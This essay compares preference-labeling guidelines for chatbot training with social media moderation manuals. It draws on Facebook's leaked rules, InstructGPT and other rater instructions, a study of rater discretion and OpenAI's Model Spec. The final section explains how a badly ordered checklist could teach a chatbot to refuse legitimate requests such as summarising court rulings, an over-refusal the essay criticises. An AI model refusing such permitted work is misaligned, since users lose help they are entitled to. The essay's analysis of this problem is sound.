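# Preference-labeling guidelines and the governance of content moderation rulebooks

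## What the two rulebooks decide

In preference labeling, people called raters compare two responses that an AI model has written to the same prompt and record which is better. They follow written instructions called a labeling guideline. AI developers train chatbots on the recorded judgements, called preference labels, so the guideline's wording affects when a chatbot refuses a request, how it handles a medical question and what tone it takes.

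Content moderation is older than preference labeling. Social media companies pay moderators to decide which posts to remove, keep or restrict, and give them a moderation manual of internal rules and training material, which is usually much longer than the rules users can read. Platforms have used large outsourced workforces for this work for some fifteen years, and journalists and academics have documented many of the failures, often from leaked manuals. Labeling guidelines have had far less of that scrutiny. Where the two documents do the same job, AI developers can learn from platforms' mistakes. How far they do the same job depends partly on what happens to a label after a rater makes it.

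### From a label to a chatbot's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict which words come next across an enormous body of human writing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that a model at this stage tends to reproduce whatever patterns its training text contains, harmful and biased speech included. The dominant remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Coyne describes in four steps:

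1. Raters compare or rank responses by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several raters have judged the same responses, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the results. This is a separate model that gives any response a numerical score, including responses no rater has seen.
4. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

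Together, the labels make up the reward data. Some developers skip steps 3 and 4 and train the chatbot directly on the labels, with methods such as Direct Preference Optimization. The guideline matters just as much there, since the chatbot still learns from the labels. People also still do some of the work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a 404 Media report in September that OpenAI uses human raters called "AI trainers".

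Choosing between two responses can be hard. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a screen on which an earlier version of ChatGPT offered its user two responses from different test models. The responses were so similar in content that the choice was partly a matter of chance.

To turn choices like these into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. (Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey of RLHF, call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.) It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

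P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B. The function sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time.

Training works in reverse, starting from the labels and looking for scores that would make them likely. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1. If 95 chose A, it is about 2.9, and for an even split it is zero.

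The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so a label doesn't show whether either response is good. A 73–27 split also produces the same gap whether the 27 were careless, had misread the guideline or had a principled objection to A. These cases are indistinguishable in the reward model's training data unless the developer records more than the choice.

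### How a platform decides about a post

Facebook's system is unusually well documented. Vice's *The Impossible Job*, a 2018 investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked training documents, interviews with moderators and a visit to the company's headquarters. At that time Facebook had a public and an internal version of its rules. The public Community Standards set out what Facebook did not allow, but often left out the words, symbols or images that would make an otherwise acceptable post removable. They also omitted how many violations would lead Facebook to remove a whole page or profile. The internal manual contained those details.

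A policy team of lawyers, public relations staff, former policy specialists and crisis managers wrote the rules. Staff in 11 offices joined a twice-monthly meeting, the Content Standards Forum, to discuss proposed changes. The company usually consulted outside groups, but its own employees did all the drafting.

More than 10 million posts a week reached moderators after users reported them or software flagged them. Facebook aimed to review every user report within 24 hours and to get fewer than one decision in a hundred wrong. Moderators could pass a post up to a higher level if the rules did not settle it, a step known as escalation, and the hardest cases ultimately went to a group called Risk and Response.

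Most of the people at the bottom of this structure worked for contractors. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes a site in Phoenix, Arizona, that the outsourcing firm Cognizant ran for Facebook. A moderator there handled up to 400 posts a day, spending under 30 seconds on each to decide whether it broke a rule and, if so, which one. "Subject matter experts", who earned a dollar an hour more, helped with questions. Each week, Facebook picked 50 or 60 of each moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions for audit. A Cognizant quality checker reviewed those, and full-time Facebook employees then reviewed some of the checker's work.

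Dave Willner, later Facebook's first head of content policy, told Vice that when he joined the company's moderation team, the rules filled only a single page and ended with an instruction to take down anything that made moderators uncomfortable. He summarized them as "Hitler is bad and so is not wearing pants." In 2009, twelve people moderated Facebook, which had more than 120 million users.

The single page of rules became unworkable as Facebook spread into countries its staff knew little about. In June 2009 a video of the killing of Neda Agha-Soltan, an Iranian protester, circulated widely on the site, and the company decided to leave it up. Willner remembered this as the moment when the staff understood what kind of site they were running. Facebook also tried telling moderators to use their own judgement, but they disagreed too often, so it switched to criteria they could apply by answering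 yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. By 2018 some training presentations were hundreds of slides long.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied these systems, told Vice that many of the rules came out of rapid responses to public relations disasters and that the company never had a chance to be philosophical about them. That history is a reason to be cautious about treating a mature manual as a model of good drafting, since much of its detail is there because particular posts happened to cause trouble.

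### A survey and a moderation system at once

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. As in a survey, the developer puts questions to a group of people, filters their answers and aggregates them into one result. That result then serves as moderation by determining which outputs a model may produce and which it suppresses.

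They challenge the common picture of RLHF as a way to learn what people want without anybody having to write it down. They argue that in practice developers tell raters beforehand what good behaviour is and then discard or merge the disagreements, so the training signal carries a narrow view of how a model ought to act. They focus on how developers select and instruct raters. Judged as survey research, current practice falls short on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is meant to measure), on defining whose opinions the raters represent, and on aggregation and interpretation. Judged as moderation, it places its rules deep in the system, where outsiders struggle to examine them. People can complain when a platform deletes their post, but a sentence that a chatbot has learned never to write leaves no comparable trace.

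D'Alonzo and colleagues base this on a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards (documents on a model's testing and risks) and product documentation since 2017. This evidence supports claims about what OpenAI has chosen to disclose better than claims about daily practice there or elsewhere.

Some labeling instructions directly support the moderation half of the argument. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper that shares its main title with the textbook, quotes early instructions that asked raters to score each response from 1 to 7 and judge whether it contained violent or sexual content. The instructions also listed warning signs, most of which a Facebook moderator would have recognised, including personally identifying information and requests for content denigrating a protected class, meaning a group defined by a trait such as race or religion.

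The two halves of the thesis conflict, though, on how to treat disagreement among raters. A pollster who finds a 60–40 split reports it as the result, while a moderation manager whose staff split 60–40 on the same post has a training problem or a badly written rule. A developer can't treat disagreement both ways on the same question, and so has to decide whether raters are there to give their own opinions or to apply a rule.

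### Three jobs a rater might have

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which developers often mix without noticing. Raters may be an *extension* of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what some community believes. Or they may have *authority*, somewhat like a small legislature, in which case the developer has a reason to act on their choice because they are a representative group.

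Take the question of whether a response is harmful. A rater working as an extension tries to answer as the company would, and the company loses nothing by overruling a wrong answer. If the rater is there to supply evidence, the company would be irrational to ignore an answer merely because it disagrees. With authority, the group's answer carries weight even when the company thinks it mistaken. Most of the practical choices in a labeling project follow from the role, as Coyne sets out:

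| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that suits the role | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Noise around the designers' view |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | At least one rater is wrong |
| Evidence about a community | A representative pool, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | A real spread of views, worth keeping |
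| Authority | A random and representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Dissent, for a fair voting rule to settle |

A Facebook moderator is plainly an extension of the company. Monika Bickert, who led the policy team, told Vice that reviewers removed posts that met the company's criteria and were not asked whether they themselves found a post hateful. Preference labeling is comparable to moderation when labelers have this same role. Audits, retraining and accuracy scores make sense when the rules have an owner whose answer is correct by definition.

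At least some preference labeling fits the same description. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project that used RLHF to make a language model follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and favoured applicants whose answers matched their own. Coyne treats gold items, test questions whose answers the guideline's owners set in advance, as a clear sign of the extension role. This seems right, because gold items test whether raters give the company's answers rather than asking for their own opinions.

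Other projects fit less well. Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for evidence, which the researchers diluted by discussing hard cases with raters on Slack. Coyne also classifies a DeepMind project from the same year as a search for evidence, because its raters judged whether responses broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. That classification is debatable, because checking a text against someone else's rules is nearly what a moderator does, and whether a remark counts as financial advice depends a good deal on what whoever wrote the rule had in mind.

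The platforms' methods would do damage where raters represent a community or hold authority. Dropping raters who disagree with the company removes the people whose views it set out to collect, and Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". A partial exception arises when designers only want the model to match the community's sense of what is offensive. Raters who extend that wish should be good at judging what the community finds offensive, so an answer key of the designers' own opinions would be the wrong test for them.

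Coyne recommends splitting labeling into separate questions and assigning each the role it calls for. The company can decide a chatbot's tone, but judging a medication dose calls for knowledgeable raters, and judging whether a song lyric is offensive calls for a reading of community opinion. Coyne thinks democratic authority should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election. These proposals concern what developers ought to do, but a company that already has a written policy on offensive language and grades its raters against it is running something close to a moderation operation, whether or not it should be, and the platforms' experience applies to it.

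Many guidelines leave the rater's role unstated. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but their instructions didn't specify whether to use the company's sense of those words, the raters' own or the public's. Coyne suspects that this kind of confusion partly explains the low agreement that RLHF researchers often report.

### Where the comparison is weak

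A moderation decision concerns one post by one person, who can see that the post is gone, can often find out which rule it supposedly broke, and has an obvious reason to complain. No one is in that position with a preference label. The developer pools it with thousands of others to train a reward model, and it ends up affecting people who have never seen the label and could not trace an answer back to it.

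Pooling labels limits the effect of any one rater's mistake. In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 raters preferred response A, one rater's change of mind would move the predicted preference from 73% to 72%, whereas a moderator's mistake directly affects whoever wrote the post. So careless errors scattered at random should do less harm in labeling than in moderation, provided there are enough labels to outweigh them. But pooling does not remove errors that most raters share. If a sentence in the guideline leads most raters to prefer long answers, or to penalise any mention of drugs, the reward model learns that mistake and applies it to prompts that no rater ever saw. AI developers can therefore learn more from the platforms' experience with badly written rules than from their experience with inattentive staff.

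A moderator decides whether a post breaks a rule, while a rater usually decides which of two responses is better, even if both are bad. Much of a moderation manual consists of thresholds, which do not translate directly into comparisons. They carry over more easily to the separate flags for violent or sexual content that some labeling instructions include.

Moderators' decisions on single posts were sometimes pooled too. According to Vice, Facebook trained many of its own detection tools on these decisions, so the removal of one post in Phoenix could also affect other users later. In this respect, the platforms were already producing something like reward data.

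### Two accounts from the workforce

Much of what outsiders know about how moderators and raters apply their rules comes from journalists. Two investigations are especially informative, though both rely on small numbers of workers.

Newton's article appeared in The Verge in February 2019. Over three months he interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant's Phoenix site, which had about 1,000 moderators. All had signed agreements not to discuss the work, and he gave them pseudonyms. Facebook then invited him to visit the site, where he interviewed five workers who had volunteered to speak. The head of the site sat beside them, and they said they felt safe and supported in the job. A Facebook spokeswoman told him the stories he had heard did not reflect the daily experience of most of the company's contractors.

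She may have been right about most contractors. The dozen people who chose to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of 15,000 reviewers worldwide, so the article cannot establish how common any experience was. The five volunteers are even weaker evidence, given who was in the room. Newton is more reliable on procedure, such as how audits worked and where instructions came from, because several workers could describe the same system independently and he often states how many of them told him a given thing.

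The second investigation, by The Guardian in 2025, concerned raters who worked for Google through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company. Thousands of them rated and moderated the output of Google's AI products, including the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. The Guardian spoke to ten of them, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. They earned $16 to $21 an hour. In Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, one rater describes being pressured to work faster on material that included chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Some were "super raters", a group that included writers and teachers. They reviewed, edited and rewrote Gemini's responses, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

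Ten people out of thousands is again a small sample, and these workers were in a labour dispute. Months earlier, Fortune (2025) had covered a complaint alleging that workers were illegally silenced over pay, and quoted a super-rater team's task lead who had circulated a union survey about working conditions. People in that position have reason to stress the job's problems, though they probably also know those problems well.

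Google disputed the account of how the ratings are used, which matters more here than the working conditions. A spokesperson said the ratings help the company measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the GlobalLogic raters were evaluating Gemini, and their judgements were not reward data in the strict sense. The ratings could still affect the models indirectly. In Google Search, no single score from the roughly 16,000 contract raters changes a web page's ranking, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that the pooled scores help to test and train the ranking systems. Google may handle ratings differently for Gemini, which is a separate product. The rewriting of responses looks like more than measurement, but it does not prove that the rewritten text was used in training. The Guardian's interviews are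 therefore much better evidence of how a large rating workforce operates under guidelines and deadlines than of how any one rating affects Gemini.

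## Writing rules that different people can apply

A town that wants safe streets can set a speed limit of 50 km/h, or it can require drivers to go at a reasonable speed. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. Two police officers with the same radar reading will reach the same answer under the rule, but they will also fine someone who is rushing a bleeding passenger to hospital along an empty road. Under the standard they can let that driver go, but they may disagree about the next driver, who could not have known beforehand what either would think reasonable.

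People who write moderation manuals and labeling guidelines choose between rules and standards sentence by sentence. "Prefer the less harmful response" is a standard, while "prefer the response that doesn't state a drug dose" is a rule. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow a related distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A rule either applies to a case or it doesn't, whereas principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" have weight, and when they conflict, somebody has to decide which weighs more.

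### Why Facebook chose tick-boxes

In its early days, Facebook simply told moderators to take down hateful content. MySpace, then a competitor, took a similar approach. Its 2009 policy prohibited content that targeted a group to make its members "feel bad", and the company gave moderators wide latitude to delete Holocaust denial, which it considered an easy decision.

Dave Willner told Vice that Facebook had tested the instruction "use your judgment". Two moderators judged the same material without knowing each other's answers, and often disagreed. "If you can't ensure consistency, Facebook functionally has no policy," he said. Monika Bickert gave a similar reason for replacing judgement with tick-boxes, saying that reviewers in California and Dublin might differ about what is hateful but can both check a post against listed criteria.

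Willner gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much moderators disagreed or how much the tick-boxes reduced the disagreement. The test also measured only whether moderators agreed, and they can agree perfectly while ticking the same badly chosen box.

Tick-boxes also produced better data for the detection tools that Facebook trained on moderators' decisions. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, told Vice that until 2017 the company had kept no record of why moderators deleted posts. He also said that each exception or regional variation makes the policy fit more cases but may lead to more errors, while a simple rule is easier to apply but handles unusual posts worse.

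### What the literal rules let through

Some of the resulting rules were odd but harmless. According to a training questionnaire, moderators could allow doctored photos of Taylor Swift and Donald Trump with an anus in place of the eyes or mouth. They had to remove a similar photo of Kim Jong Un that also involved a sex toy, because the exception for public figures did not extend to sexual activity. It would be hard to derive this rule from a general value, but two moderators could easily apply it the same way.

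Other slides that Vice obtained are harder to defend:

- Facebook banned white supremacy but allowed white nationalism. Moderators were to leave up a call for an exclusively white state unless it explicitly excluded people with other protected characteristics. The historian Ibram X. Kendi objected that white supremacists had long presented themselves as separatists to look respectable. Facebook replied that it also had to consider how a ban would affect Black separatist groups, the Zionist movement and the Basque movement.
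- An antisemitic cartoon had a caricatured Jewish man boasting that Jews had blown up the Twin Towers. Moderators were to leave it up, because the caricature did not count as hate speech without a further attack, such as a caption calling Jews greedy. Facebook defended this decision, pointing out that the image often appeared beside political speech it did not want to delete.
- An image labelled transgender and genderfluid identities as mental disorders. It stayed up because it did not depict a person. Facebook later told moderators to remove it as a statement of inferiority.
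- Moderators removed attacks on "women" but not on "women drivers", because drivers were not a protected group. Facebook later reversed this too.

In the last three cases, the rule depended on something a moderator could check quickly, such as whether the picture included a person, and that feature had little to do with why the post was offensive. The white nationalism rule is easier to excuse, because Facebook wanted one sentence to cover every separatist movement in the world, and any such sentence was likely to be unfair to some of them.

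The moderators who spoke to Vice criticised the method more than these slides. One, whom the article calls Marcus, thought Facebook wanted rules so detailed that they were "idiotproof". Trainers told moderators to consider a post as a whole, but Marcus said the scoring system pushed everyone towards "using the most clearly defined lines as the standard". Another moderator thought hate speech was extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to capture in a written policy.

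The tick-boxes didn't remove judgement either. Moderators still had to decide whether a photo met the definition of cleavage, whether a post was sarcastic, and which reason for a removal was correct. Marcus gave the example of an insult to Ivanka Trump that contained a slur for Jews. The slur alone was enough to delete the post, but moderators could argue for days over which reason to select.

A bad literal rule may do more damage in preference labeling than a vague standard. Raters tend to disagree when a standard is vague, so the reward model learns little from their labels. When a literal rule is clear but mistaken, they almost all choose the same wrong label, and agreement statistics will look excellent despite the error.

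Meta, Facebook's parent company, later wrote rules for its chatbots in much the same style. A leaked document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's products, according to Reuters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Marketing AI Institute reports that it permitted false medical claims if they came with a disclaimer, and arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people if they avoided dehumanising language. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was revising it. As with the cartoon, whether content was acceptable seems to have depended on one easily checked feature.

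### What labeling guidelines tell raters

Several later guidelines build on OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT's raters. The researchers asked raters to judge responses on three qualities and gave examples of each. A helpful response follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. A truthful response is accurate and corrects false premises, so that a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail learns that she didn't. A harmless response avoids causing people physical, psychological or social harm, or damaging property, the environment or important institutions.

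Raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks. They could reverse that order if three conditions held together:

1. One response was much more helpful than the other.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task did not belong to a high-stakes field such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters were to choose the one less likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they could not tell. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

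This is written as a rule, but its key terms are standards. The researchers did not define "much more" or "slightly less", so two careful raters could agree on every fact about a pair of responses and still choose differently. The customer-assistant test makes this more likely because it encourages raters to use their own taste, while the rest of the document has them apply OpenAI's criteria.

These well-known instructions were also for the final evaluations. When collecting labels to train the reward model, the researchers had told raters to put helpfulness first. They were still exploring how to train a model to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and saw a risk that it would refuse innocuous requests. A detailed answer with a small safety problem could therefore have won during training and lost during evaluation.

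Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that supplies expert raters, puts helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness. It also leaves open how large a trade-off is acceptable, but it has raters write down any trade-off they made. Those notes let a developer tell whether a rater overlooked a danger or noticed it and thought it minor.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, left much more to raters' judgment. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters marked their preference on a scale from 1 (response A was much better) to 8 (response B was much better). They could do light research on an unfamiliar subject or skip the task. Lambert asked them to watch for incomplete text and listed two common faults: a response that only promises to do what the user asked, and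 one that drifts into an invented conversation between a person and an AI.

Lambert derived the page partly from the InstructGPT instructions but dropped truthfulness and harmlessness, so it has no competing aims to rank. If one response is charming but false, the rater decides how much the falsehood matters. The scale also has no midpoint, so raters who see a tie must pick 4 or 5, which record a slight preference for A or B. Some of the recorded preferences will therefore be nearly random.

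That openness is defensible if the developer wants to learn what people like. In Coyne's terms, the raters are then supplying evidence, and nobody can mark an honest report of personal taste as wrong. It works poorly for carrying out a company policy, because it gives raters no policy to apply.

The safety guidelines of Surge AI, a data-labeling company whose contractors work on commercial chatbots, are closer to a moderation manual. The magazine Inc. exposed them in 2025. According to Futurism, they covered topics including medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence, and gave reasons for some of their examples. Under the guidelines, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push a "gay agenda". It may answer a request for a good joke about gay people, provided the joke does not insult them or put them at risk of harm.

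Raters learn more from seeing those two requests together than from seeing either alone. A rater who saw only the refused essay might conclude that the chatbot should avoid the subject of gay people altogether. With the joke beside it, the rater can see that the problem is the hostile claim about a group.

Another pair is less successful. The chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?", yet it may give a general, high-level explanation of avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances. The two differ in the amount of detail, and raters have to decide for themselves when an explanation stops being general. Futurism observes that "illegal" is similarly unclear because laws differ between countries. In its account, the examples settle conflicts between helpfulness and safety one request at a time, with no general order of priority.

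Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, and that its examples were intentionally provocative. But the document was last updated in July 2024, about a year before Inc.'s report, so "several years old" is at best incomplete. Surge may still be right that the document had little influence, and assuming that any particular chatbot learned from it would be a mistake.

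### How much the wording leaves to the rater

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure "alignment discretion", the freedom raters have when principles conflict or give no answer. Their method needs a list of principles and a judge that can decide, for each principle separately, which of two responses follows it better or whether neither does. They took 21 principles, including "be helpful", "avoid racism and sexism" and "protect free speech", from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered public input on how a chatbot should behave. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

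Every pair of responses then belongs to one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. All the relevant principles might favour giving the number 911 over vaguely advising someone to call the emergency telephone number.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses. "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "see a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert.
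- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

In the consensus group the principles have already settled the matter, so a rater who chooses the other response is using discretion arbitrarily, in the study's terminology:

arbitrariness = P(rater opposes the principles | the principles are in consensus)

In the conflict group, each choice shows which principle the rater put first. If raters side with "avoid harm" in 73 of 100 clashes with "be helpful", its supremacy over "be helpful" is 0.73. The researchers combine these head-to-head results into one weight per principle, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. They use the same sigmoid function as a reward model, so a supremacy of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of about 1 between the two principles' weights.

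A third measure, discrepancy, is the percentage of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings score 100%, and unrelated rankings would score about 50% on average.

The team applied these measures to two public datasets of human preferences, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 test pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 pairs). In both, about 80–85% of pairs fell into the consensus or indifference groups, and the rest involved a conflict. Human raters went against a consensus 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data. In the PKU data, they did so 14.4% of the time when giving an overall preference, 20.0% when judging only helpfulness and 14.0% when judging only safety.

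The researchers also measured reward models they had trained on these labels, and language models that chose between the same responses. All discrepancies below are relative to the human raters' overall preferences.

| Source of the choices | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy, Anthropic data | Discrepancy, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
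| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models reproduced the raters' priorities fairly well, but the two small chatbots trained with them did not. The chatbots' result is limited evidence about RLHF because the researchers asked them to pick the better of two responses, whereas RLHF had trained them to write responses. A small model can be bad at comparing texts whatever its priorities. GPT-4o's near-perfect record means very little because GPT-4o was also the judge, as the researchers acknowledge.

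The human figures also need caution, and I would not treat 28.9% as an error rate. Raters for the Anthropic dataset mostly followed their own sense of "harmful" and never saw the 21 principles, so "arbitrary" here means that they departed from guidelines they had not been given. Some will have had good reasons that the list omits, and in other cases GPT-4o may have misjudged the principle. The definition of consensus is also broad enough to include a case where "avoid professional advice" slightly favours one response and the other 20 principles favour neither.

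The findings on priorities are more useful to guideline writers. In the Anthropic data, raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked near the bottom. This order is unsurprising in a dataset about harmlessness, but it emerged from thousands of individual choices rather than from a ranking the developer had written.

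In one conversation in the dataset, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé. The human rater preferred a reply that asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. That reply fitted the principle "prioritize common good", while the rejected reply, which offered to help fix the résumé, fitted "be helpful". Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same reply as the human rater, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer of help. If a guideline includes both principles without ranking them, neither choice can be called a mistake.

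Adding principles doesn't necessarily solve this. Buyl and colleagues point out that a longer list covers more cases but probably creates more conflicts. Narrower principles conflict less often but cover fewer cases. Guideline authors can choose where raters will need discretion and rank some aims in advance, but they can't write a list that makes discretion unnecessary.

### OpenAI's move towards judgement

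OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) called it a formal framework. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support "human agency" (people's ability to choose and act for themselves), and show "care" for those their actions affect. OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style, leaving models to adapt to people's preferences.

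OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values so that they can exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Facebook, by contrast, had relied less on judgement as its decisions became more consequential.

The change is smaller than the new headings suggest. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec keeps firm safety boundaries, an order of authority among instructions, and stronger defaults such as approaching questions objectively. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds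 them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. Mowshowitz also disputes calling the deleted guidance "style", because it included instructions to love humanity and be curious.

OpenAI also limits the judgement it asks for. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns against models that follow instructions only literally and against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

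Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples don't show what to do in difficult cases. He argues that the five values often conflict, yet in these examples several considerations support the same answer. This is the gap between consensus and conflict again, since a guideline full of easy examples can look thorough and still leave every hard choice to whoever applies it.

The case for Facebook's approach is strongest where thousands of people make quick decisions and the company has to justify each one. Precise criteria let an auditor identify the step that went wrong, and they make decisions depend less on which moderator receives a post. The case for OpenAI's approach is that no author can foresee every request, but a capable reader who knows the purpose of an instruction can handle the unforeseen ones. Disagreement between people in Dublin and California also matters less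 when a single model reads the document.

I think that last advantage is easy to overestimate. A person or another model still has to judge during training whether a response showed "care" or respected "human agency". If human raters make those judgements, Willner's problem returns one step earlier. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and has promised to share results from new training methods later, so it has yet to show that values work better than detailed guidance. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) also note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance for writing such documents.

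OpenAI's choice of what to cut still seems sensible. People legitimately differ about tone and formatting, and a wrong guess does little harm. Firm boundaries make more sense where a single bad answer could be dangerous. Raters need something in between for the many other questions on which the company has a view but cannot list every case.

### One request under three guidelines

Suppose a user pastes in an employment tribunal's ruling and asks for a short summary. The ruling quotes a racist slur that a manager repeatedly used against an employee. A rater might see any two of these responses:

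- *Quote* prints the slur in quotation marks.
- *Describe* explains that the manager repeatedly used a racist slur.
- *Soften* reports only that the manager was rude.
- *Refuse* declines because the text contains offensive language.

An open standard could be a single sentence:

> Prefer the response that is more useful to the user and more respectful towards the people it mentions.

A checklist might look like this:

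> 1. If only one response contains a slur, choose the other.
> 2. If only one response does what the user asked, choose it.
> 3. Otherwise, choose the more accurate response.

A rule with its reason and two contrasting examples takes more space:

> A summary should report the use of a slur accurately without printing the word, unless the reader needs to see it. Describing abuse is different from committing it, and the reader needs to know that it happened. Printing the word may hurt people and often adds nothing, but hiding the abuse or refusing to summarise is worse. For a harassment ruling, labelers should prefer "the manager used a racist slur" to a summary that prints the slur. For an article about how the slur's meaning changed over a century, they should prefer a summary that prints it, because the reader can't follow the history otherwise.

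The table below gives the likely results. The entries for the open standard are guesses about how raters would read it, and the other two columns follow from the text.

| Responses compared | Open standard | Checklist | Rule with reason and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Describe* and *Refuse* | *Describe*, almost unanimously | *Describe* | *Describe* |
| *Quote* and *Describe* | Raters split | *Describe* | *Describe* |
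| *Quote* and *Refuse* | Mostly *Quote* | *Refuse* | *Quote* |
| *Quote* and *Soften* | Raters split | *Soften* | *Quote* |

The open standard works well when one response is plainly useless, but it fails when usefulness and respect conflict, because it doesn't rank them. Raters who value an exact record will choose *Quote* over *Describe*, and raters who dislike seeing the word will choose *Describe*.

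Under the checklist, every careful rater chooses *Refuse* over *Quote*, since step 1 ends the comparison before the rater considers whether the user got a summary. A reward model trained on such labels could learn that refusing is better than quoting an offensive source. The chatbot might then refuse to summarise court rulings, novels and history books, which is over-refusal, even though the raters agreed on every label that caused it. Swapping steps 1 and 2 fixes this comparison but still makes *Soften* beat *Quote*, so an inaccurate summary wins. The author could add an exception for quotations, then another for quotations that serve no purpose, and would soon be adding one exception after another, as Facebook did.

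The InstructGPT researchers faced a version of this problem when they had raters judge how toxic a model's continuation of a text was. Raters gave an absolute score and a relative one, which was zero if the output was about as toxic as they would expect from the input. On the relative scale, a summary of the tribunal's ruling could quote the slur without penalty. But the score would not measure whether the reader needed the word, which is the difference between the ruling and the article about the slur's history.

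The rule with a reason handles both documents, but it takes about a hundred words to cover one narrow type of request. A guideline with several hundred such entries would be as long as a moderation manual, and hurried raters might match a new case to whichever example it superficially resembles. Some requests will also fall outside both examples. If the user pastes in a racist forum post and asks for a summary in the author's own voice, the distinction between describing abuse and committing it favours a neutral third-person summary, but a rater could fairly object that the user asked for something else. The guideline's owners would have to decide that case and add their answer to the text, so raters need a way to report it to them.

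## Measuring consistency across workers

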